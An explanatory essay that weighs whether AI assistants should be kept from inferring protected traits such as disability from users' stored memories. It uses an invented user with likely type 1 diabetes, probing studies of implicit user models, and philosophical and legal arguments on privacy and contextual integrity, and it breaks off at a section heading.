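# Should AI Assistants Be Restrained from Inferring Protected Traits?

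## How an assistant comes to infer a protected trait

An AI assistant is a system built on a language model that answers a person or acts for them, often with access to their email, calendar or files. Most of the large assistants now keep information about a user and draw on it in later conversations. With enough of this information, an assistant can work out things the user never stated, including protected traits. These are characteristics, such as disability, race, sex, religion or age, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. People disagree about whether developers should try to prevent assistants from making these inferences or accept the inferences and control what happens next.

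The dispute uses several terms from discrimination law. Disparate treatment, which European and UK lawyers call direct discrimination, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, as when an employer rejects an applicant for being diabetic. Disparate impact, which they call indirect discrimination, is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a neutral rule that lacks sufficient justification. For example, a ban on breaks during a shift applies to everyone but falls harder on people who have to eat at set times for health reasons. A proxy is a neutral feature that stands in for a protected trait, as a postcode can for race, though lawyers and philosophers still disagree about what makes a feature a proxy.

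### What the assistant remembers

A language model on its own keeps nothing about a user between conversations. Software around the model saves text and later puts it back into the model's context, the text the model processes to produce a reply. *It's (Getting) Personal*, a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), compares the running text of one conversation to sticky notes and long-term memory to a filing cabinet.

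The simplest form of assistant memory is a list of saved notes. ChatGPT got one in April 2024, when a user could type "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July" and it would save the note. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company added a background process in April 2025 that creates a memory from past chats without being asked. In June 2026 it began rolling out a new memory system built on that process. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves separate topics while the user chats and can also search old conversations for relevant passages.

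Access to mail and files gives an assistant much more to infer from. A person's inbox holds pharmacy receipts and appointment reminders that they would never think to type into a chat. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. Google tells users who connect their apps that Gemini can offer "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world".

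*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that assistants usually add a fixed set of memories to the context at the start of every conversation. A note from a chat about holidays can therefore be in the model's context when the user asks for help with a job application. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's current memory as more selective, saying the system looks for personal context only when it is likely to improve the answer.

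### Where an inference can arise

An assistant can go beyond remembering what a user said and draw conclusions from it. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) describes two hops: the first extracts facts the user stated, and the second derives something the user did not state. In the paper's example, Alice asks a chatbot to help write an email requesting sick leave. She doesn't mention her role at work, how she gets on with her manager or what is wrong with her, but a language model can plausibly infer something about all three without being asked.

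The second hop can take place in a written profile. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison prompted ChatGPT to print the summary it held on him, and Schneier on Security's *What LLMs Know About Their Users* reproduced long passages. Some lines recorded plain facts, such as his home town, while others characterised him as someone who "frequently cross-validates information" and "an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans". None of this is a protected trait, but a process that can piece together the pelican line from scattered chats could piece together one about a chronic illness from chats about food and travel, unless a developer blocks it. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that the 2026 version keeps inferences alongside what users have stated. A wrong inference is harder for users to spot than a wrong fact they typed themselves,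 particularly since OpenAI acknowledges that the summary page may leave things out.

A conclusion can also appear in the model's reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate text before they answer, and users often see little or none of it. A sentence like "this person probably has diabetes, so look for a fridge" could shape a hotel search without the user seeing it. *Leaky Thoughts*, a 2025 study of reasoning traces, found a lot of sensitive user data in them, even when the researchers had told the model to keep it out. Most of that data repeated what was already in the prompt, so the finding concerns copying more than inference, but it still makes the trace an obvious place to look for inferred traits.

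The hardest case is an inference that exists only as a pattern in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers use the term "user model", which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines as the set of inferences a language model makes about its user. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for a user model in an open chatbot from Meta. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The probes were between 94% and 98% accurate on synthetic conversations. The researchers then changed the activations directly. The chatbot had offered direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when they altered its activations to represent a user of low socioeconomic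 status, it said that no direct flights existed.

The probe scores are weaker evidence than they look. If the wording of a conversation reveals the user's gender, a probe may succeed even if the model hasn't inferred it. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) re-examined four influential probing studies, including one on user demographics, against what the input text alone could predict, and concluded that the text largely explained some of the claims. This objection applies less to the Hawaii result, because that result involves a change in behaviour.

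In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) asked five models for film recommendations after matched pairs of conversations. One conversation in each pair contained cues such as a mention of Kwanzaa, the other did not, and neither named a demographic group. Cues associated with Black users and with children shifted the recommendations in all five models, while cues associated with White users shifted them in none. Where the shift was strong, larger differences in activations between the paired conversations went with larger changes in recommendations, and removing the difference could suppress the change. The models were small, and film recommendations are low stakes. "Inference" may also be the wrong word for a shift in activations, but that hardly matters to the user, because the answer changes as if the model had inferred the trait.

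Asking an assistant what it has concluded about a user won't reliably show what it has inferred either. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) directly asked the model Kimi to guess users' traits, and Kimi beat the strategy of always naming the most common group only for gender and English proficiency. Probes on the activations of two other models, Gemma and Llama, beat that strategy in some of the later layers.

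### A worked example

Ruth, an invented user, has never mentioned an illness to her assistant. Over several months, it has saved four notes about her: she uses a cooler bag on flights, she gets irritated skin under an adhesive patch, she eats at fixed times, and she orders unsweetened drinks. Type 1 diabetes would explain all four. People with the condition need insulin, which spoils in heat, and many wear a glucose sensor or an insulin pump stuck to the skin. The condition usually counts as a disability under US and UK discrimination law.

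To estimate how strongly the notes suggest type 1 diabetes, suppose 0.5% of users have it. Each cue has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the cue is among people with the condition than among people without it. Ruth and the figures below are invented.

| Note in memory | Likelihood ratio | Probability of type 1 diabetes so far |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.5% |
| Cooler bag for flights | 5 | 2.5% |
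| Irritated skin under a patch | 6 | 13% |
| Fixed mealtimes | 4 | 38% |
| Unsweetened drinks | 3 | 64% |

The calculation first converts the 0.5% probability to odds of 0.005 to 0.995, or about 0.00503. If the cues are independent, their ratios multiply to 5 × 6 × 4 × 3 = 360. The new odds are 0.00503 × 360, or about 1.81, which gives a probability of 1.81 / 2.81, or about 64%. Without the note about the patch, the multiplier is 60 and the probability is about 23%.

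No single note comes close to establishing the condition. *DP-MemView* (2026), a design for more private memory, starts from the observation that several memories together may imply a protected attribute that none of them states on its own. The same memory may also be evidence for more than one attribute. Ruth's fixed mealtimes could equally support a guess about religious observance.

The 64% comes from multiplying the ratios, which is valid only if the cues occur independently both among people with the condition and among people without it, and real cues do not. Someone on a strict diet is likely to have both fixed mealtimes and unsweetened drinks, so the second cue adds little after the first. If it adds nothing, the estimate stays at 38%. A person with type 2 diabetes who uses insulin may also show all four cues, which lowers the estimate further (though a guess of "diabetes" would then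 be right). Dependence can also raise the estimate. People who talk to an assistant about the practical side of managing type 1 diabetes tend to mention the bag and the patch together, which makes the pair stronger evidence than the separate ratios suggest. A language model does not normally run this calculation, and how often real assistants guess right is an empirical question.

### Four points of restraint

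A developer or lawmaker can intervene when an assistant infers a trait, stores the inference, uses it or discloses it. Monteiro and colleagues similarly distinguish generation, retention and transmission. Use should be treated separately because an assistant can act on an inference it never discloses.

Drawing an inference means forming the conclusion. Restraint here means that Ruth's assistant, planning a trip for her, never concludes that she probably has type 1 diabetes. Training or instructions might achieve that. So might a wall, a technical barrier that keeps some information away from a task. If the trip planner receives only the note about the cooler bag, the evidence supports no more than a 2.5% probability that she has the condition.

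Storing means keeping the conclusion. The assistant could draw it while planning the trip and not write it down. But the four notes would remain, and the assistant could draw the same conclusion from them when planning next month's trip. A stricter rule would cover the notes too, but then Ruth would have to explain her mealtimes again each time. Anthropic has partly adopted this approach by keeping health and religion out of Claude's memory unless the user opts in.

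Using a conclusion means letting it affect an answer or an action. Ruth might be glad of a reminder to carry medical supplies in her hand luggage. She would probably be less glad if the assistant quietly left out jobs with long shifts when she asked about careers. A rule on use can permit the reminder and forbid the omission while the conclusion stays in memory.

Disclosing means revealing the conclusion to the user or to a third party. Even telling Ruth can expose the trait if a colleague is looking at her screen. A message to a third party can reveal the trait without naming it, which Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) call inferential leakage in *InferPriv*. In one of their examples, an assistant arranging a hotel for a user with diabetes requests a low-sugar breakfast and an in-room refrigerator for medical supplies, and the travel coordinator can guess the condition from these requests.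 The revealing cues in the models' replies also included requests for unsweetened drinks. The researchers suggest asking whether the room has a refrigerator without giving the reason.

User controls do not always make clear which of the four points they act on. OpenAI says ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references to the information but does not delete the original source. The option therefore restrains disclosure, and perhaps use, but not storage.

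### Whom the assistant serves

So far Ruth's assistant has worked for Ruth. If it is wrong about her, she gets a pointless packing reminder and can correct it. Suppose instead that an employer's assistant reads the same four facts in a job application and ranks her lower. At 64%, about 36 of every 100 applicants with her profile would be ranked lower for a condition they do not have. The other 64 would face clear disparate treatment. An insurer's assistant could raise her premium on the same evidence, and an advertiser's could decide which offers she sees. Sampson and Bogen note that targeted advertising has already drawn scrutiny for relying on protected traits, directly or by proxy.

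Users seem to care about this distinction. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users inferences drawn from their own chat histories and asked them to rate, on a five-point scale, how comfortable they were with various recipients. Average comfort was 3.75 for the AI platform itself, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that take actions. The gap is large, though the sample is small.

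The two kinds of assistant overlap. A company that runs a personal assistant may also sell advertising that draws on the conversations, as OpenAI now does. An assistant that acts only in Ruth's interest still writes to her employer on her behalf.

### Three positions

Some people think an assistant should not infer protected traits at all, because nobody can misuse or leak an inference it never made. Others accept that assistants will infer these traits and want to limit what they may do with the inferences and whom they may tell. A third group thinks assistants should be free to infer them, because an assistant that takes account of a user's circumstances can help that user more. They would have the law deal with people who use the inferences to discriminate.

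## The case that the inference should not be drawn

Nobody can leak or misuse an inference the assistant never made. That argument is about risk, and good enough security would answer it. Some philosophers go further and argue that inferring something private about a person can be objectionable even if nobody ever acts on the conclusion. Most of them had human believers in mind, so their arguments need adjusting before they apply to software, and not all of them still hold once adjusted.

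### Beliefs that wrong the person they are about

The philosopher Rima Basu, in *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, imagines a dinner after a philosophy conference. A guest whose skin is darker than most of the other guests' gets up from the table, and on the way back a fellow diner, Jim, asks where his water is. Jim had evidence for thinking he was talking to a waiter, since the waiting staff were mostly darker-skinned and the philosophers mostly weren't. He felt no ill will. Basu thinks he still owes an apology, and that it should cover what he believed as well as what he said. Philosophers call this kind of wrong, which a belief does to the person it is about, doxastic wronging. Applied to inferred traits, the argument runs:

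1. People owe it to one another to relate to each other as persons, and not as objects to study, predict and manage.
2. This duty covers what they believe about each other as well as what they say and do.
3. Working out someone's traits from statistical clues, uninvited, treats that person as an object to predict.
4. So it can wrong them, even if the conclusion is true and nobody acts on it.

The first premise draws on P. F. Strawson, who contrasted being involved with people, which leaves us open to resenting or loving them, with observing them from outside. Basu supports the second premise with cases. A racist hermit finds a photograph of a man called Sanjeev in some rubbish, concludes that he smells of curry, and happens to be right. Sanjeev never hears of it. A security guard comes to believe that a shopper has stolen a purse but doesn't bother to stop her. Basu thinks the hermit and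 the guard both wrong the person their belief is about, much as someone wrongs a partner by cheating even if the partner never finds out. For beliefs that rest on good evidence, Basu uses the example of Sherlock Holmes, who infers facts about strangers' lives from their shoes and calluses. People find this insulting even when he is right and the subject is trivial. An assistant that infers Ruth's diabetes from a cooler bag and a patch of irritated skin does roughly what Holmes does.

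These cases support less than they seem to. The hermit relies on a racist stereotype, so readers may disapprove of his racism rather than the inference. Holmes reasons well, but in the scene Basu quotes he tells Watson his conclusions, including one about Watson's figure. No case in the paper involves a belief that is true, well supported and unspoken. Ruth's assistant would have such a belief if it silently guessed right.

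It is also puzzling how morality could bear on belief at all. Moral considerations don't affect whether a belief is true, so they look like the wrong kind of reason for holding or dropping it. Marušić and White (2018) describe this puzzle in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?* and think it can be solved. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* takes the opposite view and points out that someone who commits a fallacy forms an unjustified belief but typically wrongs nobody and owes nobody an apology. Basu answers that people do seek apologies for beliefs. In Basu's example, Mark, eight months sober, comes home smelling of wine that someone else spilled on his sleeve, and his partner concludes that he has been drinking. Basu thinks she owes him an apology even before he explains, but concedes that readers who disagree simply have different intuitions.

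### Whether a model has to believe anything

Basu's argument applies only to something that has beliefs, and it is an open question whether language models do. Even if they do, a trip planner probably can't relate to Ruth as a person, so it is odd to blame it for failing to. Basu similarly allows that if Holmes cannot help seeing people as objects, his obligations to them are weaker.

The complaint could be redirected at the developer's policy of building software that studies its users. The developer has no belief about Ruth and may never learn that she exists, but someone could still object to the policy on Basu's grounds, as a way of treating people as things to predict and manage. This seems a reasonable way to rescue the argument, but it makes the developer's purpose matter a great deal, since studying users to help them is much less like managing objects than studying them to sell access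 to them.

Another problem is that a model's "conclusion" may be only a shift in probability. Philosophers call a degree of confidence, such as 64%, a credence. *Belief, blame, and inquiry* (2023) defends doxastic wronging but limits it to beliefs, partly because forming a belief ends inquiry into a question while adjusting a credence doesn't. On that view, an assistant that merely leaned towards hotels with fridges would not wrong anyone.

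This changes once the assistant writes "user has type 1 diabetes" into its memory. Later conversations start from that note, and nothing prompts the model to re-examine the evidence. Whether or not the note is a belief, it settles the question as a belief would. This version of the argument therefore supports a ban on storing the conclusion, but gives little reason to ban drawing it.

### How much evidence is enough

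Moral encroachment is the view that moral considerations can affect whether a belief is justified. On the version relevant here, the higher the moral stakes, the more evidence a person needs. Basu (2020), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, distinguishes moral encroachment from doxastic wronging, which concerns the role of beliefs in people's relationships. Someone could accept either view and reject the other.

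Renée Jorgensen Bolinger, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, discusses someone who believes that Jones is a janitor because most of the Salvadoreans at the school are janitors. Bolinger argues that this person breaks a rule of good reasoning as well as a moral one, because they accept a claim without enough justification given what a mistake would cost. Extended to protected traits, the argument is:

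1. To treat a claim as settled, a person needs enough evidence to set aside the possibility of being wrong.
2. How much is enough depends on what a mistake would cost, including what it would cost the person the claim is about.
3. Mistakes about protected traits can be costly, and statistical evidence leaves a real chance of making one.
4. So it is often wrong to treat such a claim as settled on statistical evidence alone, even when it is probably true.

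A simple decision rule, which is not Bolinger's own, shows how the stakes affect whether an assistant should act on a guess. Let p be the probability that the guess is right, B the benefit of acting on a right guess, and H the harm of acting on a wrong one. Acting does more good than harm on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, or equivalently if p is greater than H / (B + H). Suppose Ruth's assistant reminds her to pack medical supplies. A right guess might help her nine times as much as a wrong one would annoy her, so the threshold is 1/10, and the 64% from the worked example is well above it. Now suppose the assistant hides jobs with long shifts, and a wrong guess harms her nine times as much as a right one helps her. The threshold rises to 9/10, and 64% is far too low.

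The four notes are strong enough evidence to act on the conclusion for the reminder, but not for the job search. Moral encroachment is therefore a better argument for limiting how the inference is used than for banning it. The argument also weakens as inferences become more accurate, because a guess that is 99% likely to be right would be good enough for both uses.

The inference in Bolinger's example also runs the other way, from a person's group to something else about them, while the assistant infers Ruth's group from her habits. Bolinger objects partly that demographic generalisations expose members of the group to a disproportionate share of the risk of mistakes. If an assistant wrongly guesses that someone is diabetic, the person who suffers from the mistake is not diabetic. But a guess about a trait often leads to a second guess, for instance that a diabetic applicant will struggle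 with long shifts. Bolinger's objection does apply to this second guess, which an assistant could not make if it had never guessed the trait.

An assistant might try to avoid the argument by relying on the 64% probability without ever settling whether the person has the trait. In *Moral Encroachment*, Sarah Moss criticises many accounts for paying too little attention to credences, and uses racial profiling as a case study. If Moss is right that moral features bear on credences too, hedging a guess doesn't automatically excuse it.

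Other philosophers reject this approach entirely. In the Journal Entries podcast episode *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (2020), Gardiner argues that people should follow the evidence, and that racist beliefs lack evidential support or involve errors in statistical reasoning. Her standard can be nearly as strict in practice. On the invented figures for Ruth, someone who concluded from the cooler bag alone that she had type 1 diabetes would be wrong more than 97 times in 100.

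High moral stakes can also make a belief easier to justify, and *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* considers generalisations about groups where this happens. Suppose Ruth asks for a three-day fasting plan. If she takes insulin, a plan that ignores it could put her in hospital, whereas an unnecessary warning would take her a few seconds to read. Anyone who cares about the harm mistakes cause should want the assistant to consider diabetes here, on much weaker evidence than 64%.

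### Privacy over what shared facts reveal

In 2014 Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in the UK and Ireland, launched an app called Radar. It scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress. It didn't inform the people whose tweets it scanned. Samaritans said privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. Critics started a petition, and the charity took the app down permanently nine days after launch.

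Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, think the critics had a point. They argue against the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held that people can give up their privacy over something by leaving it where others will see it, even by accident. On their reading, her view implies that people also give up their privacy over whatever others can infer from it. Their own argument is roughly this:

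1. People have a right to privacy over facts such as a medical condition until they waive it.
2. Nobody can waive a right without intending to.
3. Someone who shares a fact without realising what it reveals does not intend to share what it reveals.
4. So the right still covers the revealed fact, and making an effort to work it out infringes that right.

Rumbold and Wilson's main example is Annabel, an actress who keeps her rare genetic disorder secret. She posts her DNA online to promote medical research, not knowing that a specialist could find the disorder in it. A researcher, Brian, finds it and tells the newspapers. Most people would say that Brian wrongs her. Rumbold and Wilson also accept the more surprising result that if Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and deliberately deduced the disorder from her stories, he would infringe her right even if he told nobody. Ruth is in a similar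 position, because she mentioned the bag and the patch to get help with luggage and sore skin and did not mean to reveal a diagnosis.

The duty lapses when someone can't help drawing the conclusion, as when tasting a friend's coq au vin shows that he did not spend the summer training as a chef. It applies only where there is reason to think that the person concerned wants to keep the fact private, so Rumbold and Wilson would allow software to detect flu, but not suicidal thoughts, from tweets. Other considerations can also outweigh the duty. Telling the family that a sister has lost her job may infringe her privacy but still be right if it lets them support her.

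Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the opposite view, which he calls the Inference Principle. Someone who has obtained information legitimately can infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one of his cases, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, without realising that this means his kidneys have failed. Tom infers that they have, and Mainz thinks this doesn't violate Smith's privacy. In another, Jones, who wants to keep his politics private, tells his neighbour Tim about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data and learns that people who own that kind of truck very probably vote Republican. Mainz argues that each step was legitimate, so the result is too. If Facebook does something wrong when it infers people's politics, he suggests, the wrong may lie in how it uses the inference, for example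 to manipulate voters.

Mainz also denies that waiving a right always requires intending to waive it. On some accounts consent is an act of communication, and people can communicate things they didn't mean to. That is a fair objection to the second premise, but it does not show that Ruth waived her right, even by accident, when she mentioned a cooler bag. Most listeners would not take that remark as permission to diagnose her.

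His principle also does not protect someone who obtained the information by deception, an exception that could matter a great deal for assistants. Mainz grants that Tom might have done this if he had asked about the dialysis knowing what the answer would reveal and knowing that Smith didn't. A company that invites people to connect their email knows far more than they do about what a model can infer from it. The Inference Principle covers the company if it explains this clearly, but may not if it says only that memory makes answers more helpful. An inbox is also full of facts about other people, who did not agree to share them. Mainz makes a similar concession about Facebook, which collected details of users' friends without asking the friends.

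Lauritz Munch's *Don't Look* (2021) supports Rumbold and Wilson's conclusion with a different argument. Most people agree that X-raying someone's safe violates their privacy. Munch argues that the leading explanations of why such acts are wrong can apply just as well when someone reaches private information by statistical inference. A prediction gives only a probability, so Munch proposes that people have an interest in "credal privacy", which concerns how confident others are in private facts about them. This is plausible, because an employer who is 95% sure that Ruth has diabetes can do nearly everything to her that one who is certain could.

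Mainz replies that the X-ray is wrong because of how it obtains the information, whereas the statistician starts from facts he has a right to. The disagreement seems to be that Mainz judges an inference by how its information was obtained, and Munch by what the person stands to lose. Munch's test looks better for assistants, because users can agree to each disclosure separately without knowing what the disclosures reveal together. Their agreement is therefore a poor guide to whether they would object to the inference.

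### Whether anyone can have a duty not to notice

One of Mainz's objections concerns what the duty would require. Suppose Tim knows how truck ownership correlates with voting, and knows he won't be able to stop himself from inferring how Jones votes. Mainz says that, on Rumbold and Wilson's view, Tim has at least some obligation to look away when Jones drives home and to put his fingers in his ears when Jones starts talking about the truck. If Tim had the facts but couldn't reason well enough to combine them, he would have some obligation to avoid logic courses.

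Defenders of these duties disagree about how much control over belief the duties require. Basu thinks people can be responsible even for beliefs they can't control, and that they can at least choose what evidence to look for and how to weigh it. Munch argues that privacy can require people to suspend judgement about each other's private affairs, but accepts that this assumes some direct control over belief, which is controversial.

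The objection is much weaker against software. It would be absurd for a neighbour to put their fingers in their ears, but developers routinely decide which data a program receives, and nobody would find it strange if a developer kept Ruth's health notes away from a trip planner. The objection is also weak in the truck case, because Tim deliberately asks a computer for a prediction, and a duty not to ask is an ordinary duty about conduct. The remaining question is the technical one of whether withholding data or retraining a model stops it from inferring.

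Rumbold and Wilson's account has consequences even if a model can't help inferring Ruth's condition. People who can't help overhearing their neighbours' row should avoid listening closely and should not repeat it, because they are excused only from duties they can't fulfil. Similarly, the model's developer may still have a duty not to let it save or pass on the result. This is probably the best argument for banning storage while tolerating the inference.

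Their account creates a different difficulty for a ban on drawing inferences, because what people want to keep private varies between groups. Rumbold and Wilson give the example of a photograph of an Orthodox Jewish woman with her hair down. She might consider it a serious exposure, while her neighbours in an English village might think little of it. They say that others should consider how likely she is to belong to a minority with its own norms. An assistant that followed this advice would have to estimate a user's religion to find out what it should avoid inferring. Developers can avoid this problem by fixing a list of off-limits topics, such as health and religion, for everybody, but the list will miss whatever only a few people regard as private.

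### An accurate inference that nobody uses

If the assistant infers Ruth's condition correctly, does nothing with the conclusion, and deletes it a second later, it is hard to name anyone who is worse off. Basu would say that a person can be wronged without being harmed, as Sanjeev is. Mainz thinks that merely having a thought violates nobody's rights, and he treats the truck case as even easier because the computer does the inferring.

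On one account, a person has privacy about a fact as long as others don't know it, so reading someone's diary diminishes their privacy. Munch argues in *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy* that mass data collection by the state might violate people's right to privacy without diminishing their privacy in this sense. An inference that no human reads could do the same, in which case the fact that nobody saw it would not be a complete defence.

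Munch's *Don't Look* suggests that the remaining wrong might be the risk of later abuse. He argues that this risk is part of what makes some privacy violations wrong, even when the snooper finds nothing worth abusing. A developer whose assistant infers illnesses across millions of accounts takes this kind of risk with other people's secrets. But the size of the risk depends on how long the conclusions are stored and who can access them, and it is close to zero for a conclusion that the system deletes within a second. Only Basu's argument clearly implies that the inference is wrong even then, and it is also the argument that applies least well to software.

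### Choosing when to tell, and whom

Many people with an illness or disability care a lot about how others find out. Ruth might tell her sister the day she is diagnosed, a new partner after a month, and her manager only once her probation is over. The philosopher Andrei Marmor grounds the right to privacy in this sort of control, and Rumbold and Wilson adopt his account to explain their own. For disability and illness the argument would be:

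1. People have an interest in a reasonable measure of control over how they present themselves to different people.
2. Deciding when and to whom to reveal an illness or disability is an important part of that control.
3. Someone who works it out first takes the decision away.
4. So nobody should work it out without an invitation or a good enough reason.

The word "reasonable" matters because Marmor accepts that nobody can fully control how others see them, and thinks that nobody should have too much control either. Rumbold and Wilson add that privacy doesn't stop people from judging someone's character by what they do in public. A medical condition is different because Ruth can tell some people about it and not others.

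Whether someone has a claim to know personal information depends partly on their relationship to the person it concerns. Munch discusses the philosopher James Rachels's point that a patient's health is the doctor's business and a customer's debts are the bank's, but neither is a stranger's. Who knows can also matter more than how many people know. Rumbold and Wilson mention someone who wouldn't mind the whole world knowing that they were adopted, as long as one particular person didn't.

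This makes the third premise doubtful for a personal assistant, because software may not count as someone to whom Ruth presents herself. If her trip planner infers that she has diabetes, her manager learns nothing, and she can still choose when to tell him. The ChatGPT users whom Monteiro and colleagues surveyed seem to have made a similar distinction. An employer's assistant, however, exists to inform the employer, so inferring her diabetes is nearly the same as disclosing it, and Ruth immediately loses that choice.

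Telling the user about an inference can also be a mistake. An assistant might spot signs of an illness before the user has seen a doctor or is ready to think about it. Blurting out a diagnosis would take away their control over how they learn it. But this is a reason to disclose the inference tactfully, not to avoid drawing it, and in a serious case saying nothing would be worse.

### Justifying an inference in advance

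Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who work on law and data ethics, argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that data protection law gives people much less control over what companies infer about them than over the data they hand over. They argue that inferences can do at least as much damage, and that people can hardly contest the ones they never see. They propose legally requiring companies to justify a high-risk inference before drawing it. An inference is high-risk, in their sense, if it damages someone's privacy or reputation, or if it is hard to verify and is used in an important decision.

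The company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards. An employer who inferred Ruth's diabetes from her mealtimes would struggle to meet any of these requirements. A travel assistant could easily show that a need for refrigeration is relevant to booking a hotel, but would have more trouble explaining why it needs a diagnosis, or why a guess that is wrong a third of the time is reliable.

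Mainz objects that if the law is meant to follow morality, data protection rules probably shouldn't extend to inferences from legitimately obtained information. This objection has less force against a duty to justify inferences than against Rumbold and Wilson, because that duty can rest on people's interest in avoiding bad decisions based on guesses they can't check, rather than on the claim that the inference violates privacy. Mainz's cases don't undermine that interest.

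The practical objection is more serious. A lender designs one credit score, justifies it once and runs it on a million customers. An assistant draws countless small conclusions that nobody planned, and no company could write a justification for each. A company could instead justify categories of inference, such as inferring dietary needs for travel planning, and block the rest if the technology allows. It could also apply the test when the assistant is about to save something, since software can intercept that step, but the right to reasonable inferences would then be mainly a rule about storage.

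More accurate predictions make an inference easier to defend under Wachter and Mittelstadt's test and under moral encroachment, but harder to defend under Rumbold and Wilson's argument, because they expose more of what Annabel wanted to hide. Unlike people who object on grounds of privacy, people who object to inferred traits because assistants get them wrong should therefore expect to give up their objection as models improve.

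### An assistant that serves only its user

Several of these arguments are much weaker when an assistant works for Ruth alone. Mistakes usually do her little harm and she can correct them, so moral encroachment rules out only uses like the hidden jobs, where she cannot notice the mistake. Basu accepts that treating someone as an object to predict is sometimes harmless or even invited, and that predicting people well can be a way of caring for them. Basu also quotes the poet Pat Parker, who told white people who wanted to be her friend to forget that she was Black and never to forget it. An assistant that ignored Ruth's condition would not obviously treat her with more respect. The demand for justification is also weaker, since a packing reminder is hardly an important decision.

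Rumbold and Wilson's argument remains the strongest. Radar was built to help people, but that did not settle whether it respected their privacy. Ruth can turn on memory so that an assistant remembers her mealtimes without agreeing to let it diagnose her. Her interests may outweigh the infringement of her privacy, as they plainly do with the fasting plan. For an ordinary trip, it is usually better to ask. A trip planner can ask every user whether they are carrying anything that needs to stay cold, which gives it the information it needs without inferring an illness and lets Ruth decide how much to say.

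Ruth's interest in choosing whom to tell gives the assistant a strong reason not to store the inference, but no strong reason to avoid making it. A conclusion that disappears with the reply can only help or annoy her, while a stored one remains available to whoever later controls the memory. The company may change its terms, start selling advertising or receive a court order. Munch's point about later abuse therefore applies fully to stored conclusions, even though the assistant was acting in her interest when it drew them.

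A ban on storage would fully address the concern that a saved diagnosis leads the model to treat the question as settled, because the model would have to reassess the evidence each time. It would do less to protect Ruth's privacy, because others could still infer her illness from the four notes that remain.

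## The case for limiting use and disclosure instead

The same four notes could help a trip planner find Ruth a hotel room with a fridge, or lead an employer to turn her down for a job. Some people think the harm comes from what someone does with an inference, so rules should govern how assistants store, use and disclose it. They object to banning the inference itself because a ban would prevent helpful uses as well as harmful ones.

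Limiting use and disclosure still requires a way to tell acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. Scholars have proposed judging a use by the norms of the setting where a person shared the information, or by the harm the use is likely to do. Developers have mostly left the choice to the user.

### Contextual integrity

Many people would be happy for their doctor to send their records to another doctor, but not to sell them to a marketing company. Bit by Bit's *6.6.3 Privacy* uses this example to illustrate contextual integrity, the theory that people keep their privacy as long as information about them flows according to the norms of the setting in which they shared it. Privacy in this sense differs from secrecy, because plenty of sharing is appropriate. It also differs from control, because some flows are appropriate without the person's consent, and clicking "I agree" doesn't make every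 flow appropriate.

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), Helen Nissenbaum, who developed the theory, describes a privacy norm by five parameters. They are the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition on which the information may pass, such as consent, confidentiality, sale or a legal requirement.

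Suppose Ruth's assistant is planning a trip for her, infers that she probably has diabetes, and tells the hotel. A month later, it drafts a covering letter for her job application and praises how well she manages her condition.

| Parameter | Trip planning | Job application |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ruth | Ruth |
| Sender | Her assistant | Her assistant |
| Recipient | The hotel | A prospective employer |
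| Type of information | Probable diabetes | Probable diabetes |
| Transmission principle | Ruth asked for a fridge and approved the message | The assistant added it without asking her |

The two messages contain the same type of information, but the recipient and the transmission principle have changed, so Ruth's approval of the first doesn't justify the second. Yet if Ruth asks her assistant to request a break in a day-long interview so that she can check her blood sugar, most people would find it appropriate for the employer to receive much the same information.

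Nissenbaum presumes that a flow of information that breaks an established norm is a violation, but she lets that presumption be overturned because some new flows do a lot of good. To judge a flow, she looks at the interests of the people affected, at ethical and political values, and, most distinctively, at the purposes of the setting. An employer has a real interest in hiring healthy people, which could be weighed against Ruth's interests. Nissenbaum replies that patients who expect employers to see their records may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their health and other people's. Likewise, if users expect their assistant's conclusions about their health to reach employers, many will stop asking it about their health. The purposes of a setting can also count against the individual. For example, Nissenbaum would allow doctors to pass some information to public health officials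 to contain a disease.

It is harder to say which setting an assistant belongs to. Doctors have sworn to keep patients' secrets for centuries, but assistants are only a few years old, and one may act as nurse, travel agent and careers adviser in a single afternoon. Nissenbaum accepts that many new practices have no good precedent and says that people can then judge them directly by the interests, values and purposes involved. This is reasonable, but it gives a developer less guidance than a settled norm would. The theory is clearest about employers and advertisers, where most people would reach the same conclusion without it. An assistant would also have to apply the norms case by case, and the research abstracts Schneier quotes in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* suggest that models often get this wrong, though training helps.

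### Inferences as flows of information

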